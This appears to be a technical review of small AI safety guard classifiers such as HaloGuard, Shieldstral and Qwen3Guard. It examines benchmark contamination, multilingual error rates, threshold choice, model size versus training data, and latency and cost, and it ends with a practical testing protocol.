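HaloGuard's engineers took style examples from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both versions of Aegis, then tested the guard on the test portions of the same datasets, which make up four of their seven benchmarks. *Shieldstral* states that all its test items were held out of training, but it describes its many public training sources by type rather than by name.

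Holding items out prevents a guard from memorizing the answers, but the held-out items still resemble the training data more than next month's traffic will. The same people gathered both portions by the same method, so topics and phrasing recur. If volunteers wrote the harmful prompts as long stories and the harmless ones as short questions, a guard can learn that long stories are harmful and do just as well on the held-out items. It will then flag harmless long stories when people use it.

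The training and test portions also share an annotation policy, including its mistakes. A guard trained on WildGuard's labels can learn what its annotators considered harmful, and it then scores well on the test by applying the same standard. If those annotators had labelled jokes about men as harmful, the guard would score higher for blocking such jokes.

In the GuardZoo experiment, Mo and colleagues kept ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation out of the training data. The experiment shows how little we can learn about a classifier from its score on sources used in training.

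| Retrained guard | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | Accuracy, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 91.4 | 46.4 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.3 | 36.9 | 81.5 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 90.9 | 65.6 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 90.5 | 66.1 | 84.8 |

The four guards score within a point of each other on familiar sources, but the two that score highest there score lowest on new ones. On the new sources, there is a 29-point gap between guards. The rarity of harmful items there can't explain it, because the guards were tested on the same items. Accuracy nearly hides the problem because most of the new items are harmless, so a guard that passes almost everything is still right more than 80% of the time.

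HaloGuard is not the only classifier tested on data related to its training data. WildGuard and GLiGuard were both trained on WildGuard's training set, as Zaratiana and colleagues explain. A model without that training starts at a disadvantage on WildGuard's test. *LPG* (2026), which describes a guard that follows supplied policies, reports an F1 of 84.1 on that test and rightly claims the best result only among models not trained on data from that source. Other reports could make the same distinction.

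The most extreme example is in *GuardNet* (2026), where a detector with 184 million parameters scored an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* presents this as evidence of memorization. That may be right, but the detector's makers built it to catch prompt injection, and the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful. Such a detector could let all of them through without having memorized anything.

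### Error rates in other languages

Astroware tested HaloGuard on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages. PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of translated data from WildGuard, which is also the largest of HaloGuard's listed sources of style examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* nevertheless calls the benchmark a true out-of-distribution test, claiming that the two projects share no English source. The engineers also ran the benchmark at every major training iteration and adjusted their data in response. They were therefore using it for validation, so the final score will tend to be too high.

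Even so, the results by language are poor.

| Language group | FPR, 0.8 billion | FNR, 0.8 billion | FPR, 4 billion | FNR, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

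The last two groups almost certainly contain one language each. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes these rates as coming from Astroware's own multilingual data, but weighting each group by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts gives the published overall FPR of 23.9%. The only Indic language in PolyGuardPrompts is Hindi, and the only Southeast Asian one is Thai. If the rates do come from that dataset, the table doesn't cover Tamil or Vietnamese. It also has no row for the seven African languages in the training data. Operators who need these languages would have to measure the error rates themselves.

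In Hindi and Thai, the larger model raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful prompts. Raising the smaller model's threshold would have the same two effects, so these figures can't show whether the extra parameters helped in those languages.

The English row is also odd, because the smaller HaloGuard's FPR is 22.1%, about five times its 4.3% average on Astroware's seven English benchmarks. PolyGuardPrompts has 29,240 items, or 1,720 per language, and WildGuard's own test has 1,725, so the English part is probably almost the same set of prompts. Yet the model's F1 is 95.9 on WildGuard's test and 87.1 on the English part of PolyGuardPrompts. The high FPR, together with an FNR of only 0.3%, suggests that the engineers used a much lower threshold, or perhaps a different version of the model.

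Shieldstral also does worse on prompts in several lower-resource languages, so the problem isn't peculiar to Astroware.

### New prompts and formats

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on published prompts and on 145 new ones, many of which disguise a harmful purpose. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Among the small guards, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 27.6% for the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and from 60.9% to 51.0% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3.

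The 57-point drop is far outside the margin of error of about 8 points for the new prompts. But 135 of the 145 new prompts are labeled "harmful", so a guard that flagged everything would score 93% on them. The study's author also wrote these prompts, and some of those published as examples look harmless. One asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard that allows it is arguably right. The results are good evidence that guards do worse on disguised requests than on published ones, but only weak evidence of how much worse.

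The format of the input can matter even more. In Pham and colleagues' calibration tests, several guards also had very low F1 scores on agent logs (ATBench and PolicyGuardBench) but did better on conversations with custom policies (DynaBench).

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
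| PolicyGuard, 4 billion | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| DynaGuard, 4 billion | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 74.7 on ToxicChat, but it misses nearly every harmful agent log. A user couldn't predict that failure from the ToxicChat score. PolicyGuard has the best result on the benchmark its makers published, but it fails on ATBench.

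UniGuard is a retrained version of the same small Qwen3Guard. Besides the calibration penalty, Pham and colleagues added a loss that pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats and pushes apart those of different cases. Without this loss, the average F1 on the three tests fell by 20.5 points. The base model evidently had the capacity to recognize the harm but hadn't learned to detect it in a log. The comparison slightly favors UniGuard, because it had been trained on synthetic agent logs and only the layout of ATBench's logs was new to it.

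Independent tests can disagree as well. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 59.3 for the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard on PolicyGuardBench, while *LPG* reports 77.0. The two teams may have used different prompts or different parts of the benchmark. The difference of nearly 18 points is larger than the gap between most competing guards, so anyone choosing a guard should compare the candidates using the exact prompt they intend to use.

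### New policies

Guards that accept a supplied policy need to be tested on policies they haven't seen. Song and colleagues found that image guards often recognize risky content but don't follow a rule that has changed. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test for text guards, built from 1,000 long conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The basic version has about 16 independent rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The last expresses a similar structure in invented terms, so a guard can't rely on what it has already learned about harm. The guard has to name every broken rule and no others.

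The smallest guards in the test have 8 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about small guards. The figures are the percentages of cases with a perfect answer.

| Guard and method | Basic rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20 billion, whole policy at once | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20 billion, one rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
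| FlexGuard, 8 billion, one rule at a time | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Requiring a guard to get every rule right is a harsh standard. If a guard judges each rule correctly 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 rules right in only 37% of cases (0.94^16). With 29 rules, the same accuracy gives 17%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard beats that figure when it judges one rule at a time and falls far below it when it reads the whole policy. This guard can therefore handle exceptions if someone has already grouped each rule with the exceptions that affect it. The result supports Mistral's advice to give Shieldstral one question per policy, though nobody has run Shieldstral on this test. Even a flawless guard would get a perfect score on only 85% of the basic cases if 1% of the rule labels were wrong.

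Mistral's team wrote its own test of adaptability, using a taxonomy designed from scratch with 12 broad classes, 26 subclasses and 52 narrow categories. The names and boundaries differ from those in the training taxonomy. For example, the test has four categories for hate and harassment, compared with 15 in the training taxonomy.

A language model turned a harmless text into two harmful versions, one that had to violate a target category and one that had to violate only a sibling category. A guard then answers the same question about both. In the paper's example, the question is whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, and the two versions describe an assault and a kidnapping. A guard that merely detects harm answers "yes" to both and gets the kidnapping wrong. The team wrote one fixed question for each of the 90 classes and categories, so the wording doesn't vary between guards.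 A second language model checked every item and discarded faulty ones. Both models and the harmless starting texts differed from those used to create the training data.

This careful design rules out simple memorization of category names and of one model's writing style, but it doesn't test entirely new subjects. *Shieldstral* argues that a test of adaptability needs some categories absent from training. However, its own comparison of the two taxonomies finds a related training class for all 12 test classes. The twelfth, drug crime, falls under the training class for criminal activity.

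The instructions to the language model also make the test easier than it looks, because they forbid the second version from containing any terms related to the target category. A guard could therefore do well by checking whether the words in the text match the subject of the question. In real moderation, the hard cases are texts that use the vocabulary of a violation without committing one, such as a news report on an assault. The test has no such texts, and its one-line questions contain no exceptions. Shieldstral's F1 of 91.3 shows that the model can tell kinds of harm apart, but a company with a two-page policy needs to test something different.

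### Comparing guards without a fixed threshold

*Shieldstral* applies a threshold of 0.5 to both Shieldstral and ShieldGemma. This is simple and treats both models alike, but it penalizes a guard whose scores are generally low or high, even if it ranks the items well. Here are two invented guards on a test with 200 harmful and 800 harmless items.

| Guard | Threshold | Harmful items caught | False alarms | F1 |
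|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 180 | 40 | 85.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 120 | 8 | 73.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 180 | 24 | 89.1 |

When the thresholds are set so that guards A and B both catch 180 harmful items, B raises 24 false alarms and A raises 40. B is therefore the better choice for an operator who can set the threshold, even though A seems to be 12 points better at a threshold of 0.5.

A precision-recall curve shows this by plotting precision against recall as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0. The area under the curve, AUPRC, depends on how common harmful items are. A guard with random scores gets about 0.2 on this test and 0.01 on traffic with 1% violations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on how common violations are, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag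 half of all harmless messages.

The FPR at a fixed recall is usually more useful than either area for choosing a guard. The evaluator picks the recall the service needs, say 90%, finds the threshold at which each guard reaches it, and compares their FPRs. In the example, the FPR at 90% recall is 5% for A and 3% for B. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 15% of A's flags and 23% of B's would be correct. Some guards output a label but no usable score, so they have only one operating point. To compare such a guard fairly with another, the evaluator sets the other guard's threshold to match its recall.

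*GuardNet* is one of the few reports on small detectors to include measures that don't depend on a fixed threshold. It ranks models by their best F1 at any threshold and also gives AUROC. This makes the detector's score of 0.000 easier to interpret. Flagging all 200 prompts, 100 of which are harmful, gives an F1 of 66.7, so the best F1 can't be lower than that. The score of 0.000 must therefore come from a fixed threshold, and by itself it doesn't show whether the detector ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. The best F1 slightly overstates performance because the evaluator chooses the threshold on the same 200 prompts used to compute the score.

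A curve would also resolve a contradiction in *HaloGuard 1.0*. The paper gives the larger, 4-billion-parameter model an FPR of 3.5% and an FNR of 9.6% in one place, and 4.7% and 7.7% in another. The first pair implies that this model raises fewer false alarms than the smaller one and misses about as much, while the second implies that it misses less but raises slightly more false alarms. The paper draws both conclusions, in different passages. The two pairs could easily come from one model at two thresholds, but a buyer deciding whether to pay for the larger model can't tell which improvement to expect.

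Averaging over benchmarks also distorts scores. Two of the seven benchmarks in HaloGuard's average, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 100 on both. Neither can be used to measure FPR, and if the published 4.3% counts them as zeros, the average over the other five would be 6.0%.

An evaluation should report the score at the default threshold alongside any threshold-free measures, because guard A is better for an operator who has no labelled examples for choosing another threshold.

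### A short test protocol

A buyer or builder can run most of these checks in a week or two with a few thousand messages.

1. Collect messages from the service itself, preferably written after the guard's release. About 750 harmless messages are enough to measure an FPR of 2% to within a point either way, and about 220 violations to measure a recall of 90% to within four points. Use separate messages for choosing the threshold.
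2. Have two people label every message by the service's own policy without seeing any guard's verdict. A third person settles disagreements. Put truly ambiguous messages in a group of their own.
3. Ask the maker which datasets the guard trained on, and report public benchmarks from those sources separately from the rest. If the maker won't say, treat every public benchmark as familiar.
4. Run each guard with the prompt it will have in production. Record its results at the default threshold, then choose a threshold that gives the required recall and measure the FPR on the remaining messages.
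5. Repeat the measurement for each language and each input format that the service handles. For a guard that accepts policies, include texts whose correct label changes when one rule changes, and harmless texts that use alarming words.
6. When two guards are close, count only the messages on which they disagree. If A alone is right on *b* messages and B alone on *c*, McNemar's test calculates (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). With 40 and 25, the result is 3.5. It would have to exceed 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level, so the lead could be chance.
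7. If the results prompt a second look at the labels, review a random sample of the guard's correct answers along with its failures.
8. Keep part of the test set private and unused until the final decision, and replace it once anyone has tuned a guard on it.

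## How small classifiers compare with larger ones

Most of the evidence for small guards comes from results their makers published in 2026. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter Shieldstral tied with a 20-billion-parameter guard on text, and Astroware's 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard beat rivals with up to 27 billion parameters. Each maker chose the tests and either ran the rival guards itself or copied their scores from other reports.

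### Shieldstral and a rival seven times its size

Mistral's team compared Shieldstral with guard models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on 13 text benchmarks, two of them multilingual. The closest competitor was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which reasons before giving a verdict. The team ran it at high reasoning effort. The F1 scores below come from the *Shieldstral* paper, except for the two English averages, which Lenin and colleagues calculated from Mistral's results.

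| Test | Shieldstral, 3 billion | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All text benchmarks | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| English prompts, seven benchmarks | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| English responses, six benchmarks | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| PolyGuard prompts, 17 languages | 84.6 | 83.0 |
| PolyGuard responses, 17 languages | 78.3 | 80.0 |
| New policies | 91.3 | 94.1 |

Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard tie on the overall text average, although Shieldstral, the smaller model, leads on three of the four text subsets. GPT-OSS-Safeguard must therefore be well ahead on the three results the subsets leave out, one from the Qwen Team's own test and two from RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages. If the overall average gives all 18 text results equal weight, GPT-OSS-Safeguard averages about 88 on those three and Shieldstral about 83. This deficit offsets Shieldstral's small lead in English.

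Mistral's announcement makes a stronger claim than the paper does, saying that the model "outperforms models up to 7x its size". GPT-OSS-Safeguard is the only compared model that large, and the two are level on the overall text average.

Small and large classifiers also differ less in computation than in parameter count. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter guard, notes that competing models with 20 to 26 billion parameters are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A small dense model uses all of its parameters, so it may need about as much computation per token, though it takes less memory. Shieldstral is faster than GPT-OSS-Safeguard mainly because it generates one token instead of a long chain of reasoning.

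On images, Shieldstral averaged 83.8 over three benchmarks, compared with 77.6 for the 7-billion-parameter OmniGuard. This is a clearer win than the one on text, but the competition was weaker. GPT-OSS-Safeguard can't process images, and Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5 are designed for conversations and do poorly when given only a picture. Of the two rivals built specifically for images, ShieldGemma 2 has only 4 billion parameters, and LlavaGuard, which has 7 billion, scored 81.4 and beat Shieldstral on the benchmark published by LlavaGuard's makers. The result shows that a 3-billion-parameter model can moderate images well, but Mistral's team had no purpose-built image guard above 7 billion parameters to compare it with.

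### Why averages from different papers don't match

HaloGuard is about a quarter of Shieldstral's size and averages two points higher on the same seven benchmarks of English prompts (90.9 against 88.9). Their published averages differ by six points because Shieldstral's, 84.9, also includes responses and other languages, where every guard tends to score lower.

Lenin and colleagues checked whether even that comparison is fair. For three guards that appear in both Mistral's paper and earlier reports, the seven-benchmark averages agree to within half a point. This is reassuring, but HaloGuard still has an advantage because Astroware tuned its threshold, while Mistral left Shieldstral's at 0.5.

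Other comparisons fail the same check. On PolyGuard responses, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scores 31.8 in Mistral's paper and 46.8 in the Qwen Team's. The two teams used slightly different sets of items, and the score of a guard that takes a policy as input can also change a lot depending on how the evaluator words the policy.

How Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is counted changes rankings too. Mistral's team scored the model twice, once counting controversial items as unsafe and once as safe, and averaged the two F1 scores. Astroware counted them all as unsafe. An operator would choose the setting that fits their policy, but neither comparison matches the setting to each benchmark's policy. With the better setting for each benchmark, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 88.1 on the seven prompt sets, compared with 84.7 in Astroware's table. This reduces HaloGuard's lead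 over it from 6.2 points to 2.8. Choosing the setting after seeing the scores inflates Qwen3Guard's average somewhat, but the change still shows how much of a lead can come from matching a benchmark's policy.

HaloGuard's lead over its best rival in that table, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard, is similarly uneven.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard, 0.8 billion | PolyGuard, 7 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
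| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 71.5 | +12.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 74.1 | +9.6 |
| WildGuard's test | 95.9 | 88.1 | +7.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 86.3 | +1.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 98.7 | 0 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 90.3 | −3.6 |
| Average | 90.9 | 87.0 | +3.9 |

HaloGuard was trained on examples from ToxicChat and WildGuard. Without those two benchmarks, its lead falls from 3.9 points to 1.5, and nearly all of the remaining lead comes from the OpenAI Moderation benchmark. That is still impressive for a model with a ninth of the parameters, but it is much weaker evidence that HaloGuard is better in general.

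### What size adds when the data stays the same

Comparing guards from one family avoids most of these problems, because the maker used the same policy and data at every size. The F1 scores below come from tables that Lenin and colleagues compiled.

| Family and test | 0.5 to 0.8 billion | 4 billion | 7 or 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, English prompts | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| HaloGuard, English prompts | 90.9 | 92.1 | |
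| Qwen3Guard, English responses | 81.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| HaloGuard, prompts in 17 languages | 86.1 | 88.0 | |
| PolyGuard, prompts in 17 languages | 83.8 | | 87.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, responses in 17 languages | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |
| PolyGuard, responses in 17 languages | 66.8 | | 74.1 |

Size makes little difference on English prompts. Qwen3Guard gains 1.5 points from a thirteenfold increase in parameters, and HaloGuard gains 1.2 from a fivefold increase. The larger model doesn't score higher on every benchmark. On WildGuard's test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 85.6, two points below the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

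Size matters more for responses and for other languages. The largest gap in the table, 7.3 points, is for PolyGuard on responses in 17 languages. Judging a response is harder because it requires determining what the answer adds to the request, and a larger base model has usually learned more about languages that are rare in the safety data.

Most of the benefit of increasing a classifier's size comes by 4 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion version is no better than its 4-billion version on English responses and half a point worse on multilingual ones. Within a family, 4 billion looks like a sensible size for multilingual traffic, and the smallest version may be enough for English prompts.

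Limits in the tests may partly explain why scores on English prompts barely rise with model size. A larger model can't fix a disagreement between its policy and the benchmark's. On OpenAI Moderation, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises Qwen3Guard's F1 by only 2.3 points, from 66.5 to 68.8, while treating its "controversial" label as safe raises the 4-billion version's F1 by about 12 points. Labelling errors also limit scores, and two of the seven benchmarks are so easy that even the smallest models score close to 100. A harder test with more accurate labels might show a larger effect of size.

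### What better data did for one small model

The gap between HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard at their smallest sizes is about four times as large as the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3Guard. Training data could explain this, but the two families also have different policies, base models and thresholds, and HaloGuard was trained on examples from several of the test sources. Training the same model on different data would test the effect of the data more directly.

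Astroware released HaloGuard 2.0, a guard that classifies responses token by token, in November 2026. Its first version trained on 478,532 responses and averaged 72.8 F1 on six English benchmarks. Almost 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were unsafe from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging only the user's prompt.

Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe, to the same prompt. The guard classified both responses correctly in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged the safe one alone. A guard that used the responses but classified them poorly would sometimes flag only the safe one, so the absence of such errors suggests that this guard barely used the responses.

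The team then wrote 106,043 new responses in matched pairs, trained a copy of the guard on them, and averaged the copy's parameters with the original's. The average F1 rose to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. The F1 gain of almost 11 points required no extra parameters, and it is more than four times the 2.3 points that Qwen3Guard gains on the same benchmarks when its size increases from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

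This is the best evidence among these comparisons that training can matter more than size, but it has two weaknesses. The team designed the new data around mistakes the guard had made on the six benchmarks, so part of the gain is specific to those tests. The gain also depended on averaging the two models. In an earlier round, the team instead mixed the corrective examples into the original data and retrained from scratch, and the score fell to 70.7.

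The matched unsafe examples seem to have been important too. In another early experiment, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding a matched unsafe example for each. The false-positive rate halved, but recall dropped by 17 points.

Astroware also claims the highest average on the six benchmarks.

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 | Average without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
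| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 83.6 | 86.3 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 80.9 | 84.3 |

HaloGuard leads Qwen3Guard by 0.06 points, but the team chose the thresholds on the same benchmarks used for the comparison. When the team chose them on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, HaloGuard averaged 83.3, slightly below Qwen3Guard. The ranking also depends heavily on SafeRLHF, where HaloGuard scores 81.7 and no rival exceeds 70.5. Without that benchmark, HaloGuard drops below all three of the others. HaloGuard also misses 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuard's test.

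A streaming guard has a harder task because it may have to classify a response before the response is finished. HaloGuard 2.0 is roughly level with guards that read the whole response, which is a good result for 0.8 billion parameters but doesn't show that it is the most accurate of them. The table isn't an independent test of Shieldstral either, because the Shieldstral figures are Mistral's own.

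### Where small models fall behind in other languages

Shieldstral's clearest weakness is non-English prompts. Mistral's team pooled the PolyGuard and RTP-LX results for each language and got the following F1 scores on prompts.

| Language | Shieldstral, 3 billion | Nemotron-3.5, 4 billion | PolyGuard, 7 billion | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 87.7 |
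| Spanish | 86.8 | 85.5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 87.2 |
| Chinese | 83.5 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 76.2 | 87.4 |
| Arabic | 77.9 | 83.1 | 85.6 | 74.6 | 83.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.5 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 65.1 | 78.5 |
| Remaining languages, pooled | 68.7 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 68.0 | 82.3 |

Shieldstral is ahead of all four rivals in English but 23 points behind GPT-OSS-Safeguard in Indonesian. Size can't be the main reason for that gap. Nemotron-3.5 gets the best score on the pooled languages with only 4 billion parameters, and Mistral's team ran it without reasoning. Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, does no better on those languages than Shieldstral. WildGuard, with 7 billion, matches Shieldstral's 91.4 in English but scores only 42.6 on the pooled languages.

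The kind of content probably matters as much as the language. PolyGuard's 17 languages don't include Indonesian, so the Indonesian scores must come from RTP-LX alone, which tests insults, slurs and attacks on identity. On PolyGuard, which mostly tests harmful requests, Shieldstral beats GPT-OSS-Safeguard on prompts. Shieldstral seems to be weak at recognizing toxic language outside English, which often depends on slang and local slurs that translated safety data won't contain. It may be good enough for blocking requests for weapons instructions in German, but an operator who moderates Indonesian chat should test it carefully first.

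The scores for Indonesian responses are much higher, at 94.1 for Shieldstral and 95.0 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Eight of the ten guards in the comparison unexpectedly score higher on Indonesian responses than on English ones, probably because most of the Indonesian responses are violations, which makes a high F1 easy to get.

Targeted training can help a very small model here as well. Astroware trained a second version of HaloGuard 2.0 on about a million responses in 17 languages. It scores 83.1 on PolyGuard responses, compared with 78.1 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It scored 64.9 before the team wrote corrective data, which was again based on failures on this benchmark. The 83.1 is an average across languages, and the guard misses 4.6% of harmful responses in English but 22.2% in Hindi.

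### What reasoning adds on unfamiliar policies

On policies that Shieldstral hadn't trained on, the larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard had an F1 score of 94.1 and Shieldstral had 91.3. If both scores describe the same mix of items, GPT-OSS-Safeguard made about 13 errors for every 100 violations it caught and Shieldstral made about 19, a more noticeable difference than the 2.8-point gap in F1 suggests.

*Shieldstral* offers three explanations: the larger model received a written policy for each category, it could break an unfamiliar policy down into more familiar parts, and it has more parameters. The comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed. It also covers only short policies, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard mostly failed on the long ones in SafePyramid.

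*AdaGuard* gives a better idea of how much reasoning helps. Its 4-billion-parameter guard reasons about some policies and answers directly on others. Its average F1 across all tasks was 90.3, the same as a 26-billion-parameter general model from Google and 0.2 points below GPT-OSS-Safeguard. During training, the team compared the guard's verdicts with and without reasoning. At almost every stage, reasoning corrected more verdicts than it made wrong, and by the end it corrected the verdict for nearly 23% of policies.

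This differs from what Na found on ordinary safety benchmarks, where training with reasoning made no difference. The two results are compatible because a guard that already recognizes the standard categories needs little reasoning, while a company's own rule may require it to check a definition and then an exception. Skipping the reasoning on easy policies saves time, and the result suggests that a guard with 4 billion parameters can learn which policies are easy.

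Classifiers with fewer than 4 billion parameters seem to have more trouble following a supplied policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a different guard with the same name, in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the paper's own test of user-written policies, the 4-billion version was 89.3% accurate, close to the 8-billion version. Both handled long policies well, and the 8-billion version was still 88.4% accurate on policies with 51 to 100 rules. The 0.6-billion version was less consistent, especially on DynaBench. The family comparison on English prompts did not show this because its tests never change the policy.

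Detecting that a message breaks some rule is also easier than identifying which one. The 8-billion-parameter version named exactly the right set of rules in 77.1% of cases. This may not matter to an operator who only blocks messages, but one who has to tell users which rule they broke will be wrong fairly often.

Image guards provide some evidence that a short answer can be enough. Song and colleagues trained their PolicyShiftGuard models to answer in about five tokens, the first of which gives the verdict. Across four image tests, the 7-billion-parameter model had the best overall score and the 3-billion-parameter model came second, ahead of slower models that reason at length. Three of those tests favor these guards because they change the policy or come from the same project.

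### Delay and running costs

*Jev-Guard* (2026), from a group led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compares a fast classifier with a language model trained to write out its judgements, both used to approve an AI agent's actions. The classifier takes 58 milliseconds on average, or 240 milliseconds when the software first has to find the relevant rule in a tree of policies. Over a complete agent task, reviews took 1.33 seconds with Jev-Guard and 4.80 seconds with the language model. The team observed no policy violations with either, so the extra time brought no visible benefit, but the test can't show which guard is safer.

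A single-token guard saves less computation when there are many policies. Mistral recommends asking Shieldstral one question at a time, so an operator with 20 policies needs 20 forward passes per message. A guard that writes 100 tokens of reasoning about all 20 policies together needs about 100 passes, which is about five times as many, compared with about 100 times as many for a single policy. The 20 questions can run in parallel, which keeps the delay short but doesn't reduce the computation.

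Streaming guards have different costs because they run once for every token of the response. On one H100 graphics card, HaloGuard 2.0 takes 22.2 milliseconds to score the next token of one response and 23.7 milliseconds to score the next token of each of 64 responses at once. Lenin and colleagues divide the second figure by 64 and report 0.37 milliseconds per token. If the card costs $3 per hour and is always busy, that comes to about 31 cents per million tokens.

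The 0.37 milliseconds measures the computing time used per token, not the delay users experience. Each response still waits 23.7 milliseconds per token, so the guard can keep up with a chatbot only if it writes no more than 42 tokens per second. With a faster chatbot, the application would have to slow the output, check several tokens together, or show some words before the guard has scored them. The team expected that a standard optimization would shorten the delay for a single response, but had not applied it.

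### Scoring several policies at once

Two guards released in October 2026 score several policies at once instead of asking a separate question for each. One is PolicyLM, from the company Musubi. Ponak and colleagues present it as a way to enforce custom rules in live chat, game lobbies and private messages as fast as a fixed classifier. They argue for it on the basis of speed and flexibility, and their launch post gives no accuracy figures.

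Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1 works in a similar way and generates no tokens. Zentropi explains that questions in the same prompt influence one another. A message that clearly counts as harassment may get a higher score for threats because the two questions appear together. Asking each question separately avoids this but takes one pass per policy. Zentropi says it trained the model to keep its answers independent. It also suggests asking a question again on its own when the decision is uncertain and the consequences are serious, which implies that some influence remains.

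The larger saving comes from processing the policies once and storing the result, which works because they are the same for every message. Suppose an operator has ten policies of 500 tokens each and checks a 50-token chat message. Without stored policies, ten separate calls process 5,500 tokens, and one call with all ten policies processes 5,050, only slightly fewer. With stored policies, ten calls process 500 new tokens per message, and one call processes 50. This is why Zentropi built server software for reusing policies, and why its claim that extra policies add almost no overhead comes with the condition "controlling for prompt length".

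On Zentropi's own benchmark, CoPE-B-S1 clearly outperformed its predecessor, and the company calls it the most steerable model of its size. The benchmark is meant to test the right ability, but Zentropi designed both the test and the training method, so an operator comparing CoPE-B-S1 with Shieldstral or PolicyLM would need to run all three on the same policies. ROOST and Musubi organized a workshop on October 27 where safety teams could make a similar comparison by running their own policy through PolicyLM and other open models.

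### Tests by outsiders

The most thorough outside comparison is Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The testing company ran 15 models on the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuard's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest, and averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight. It also reported recall and the share of safe prompts each guard allows, which show whether a guard tends to miss harmful prompts or block safe ones. It published the full text of its prompts, the kind of detail that would have helped to explain the 15-point disagreement over ShieldGemma.

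NVIDIA was a partner in the project and made four of the 15 models. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and nothing in the published method obviously favours NVIDIA. Still, a partner can influence a comparison through the choice of tests and competing models, even if the scores are accurate.

The test leaves several questions about small guards open. The smallest models tested have about 4 billion parameters, and neither Shieldstral nor HaloGuard is among them. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for each guard that accepts one and used it throughout, so the test doesn't measure how well a guard adapts to a new policy. All the prompts come from public English datasets that guard makers have had access to since 2024 or earlier. The timings are for one request at a time on a B200-class graphics card, so they measure delay well but don't reliably indicate the cost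 of running a busy service.

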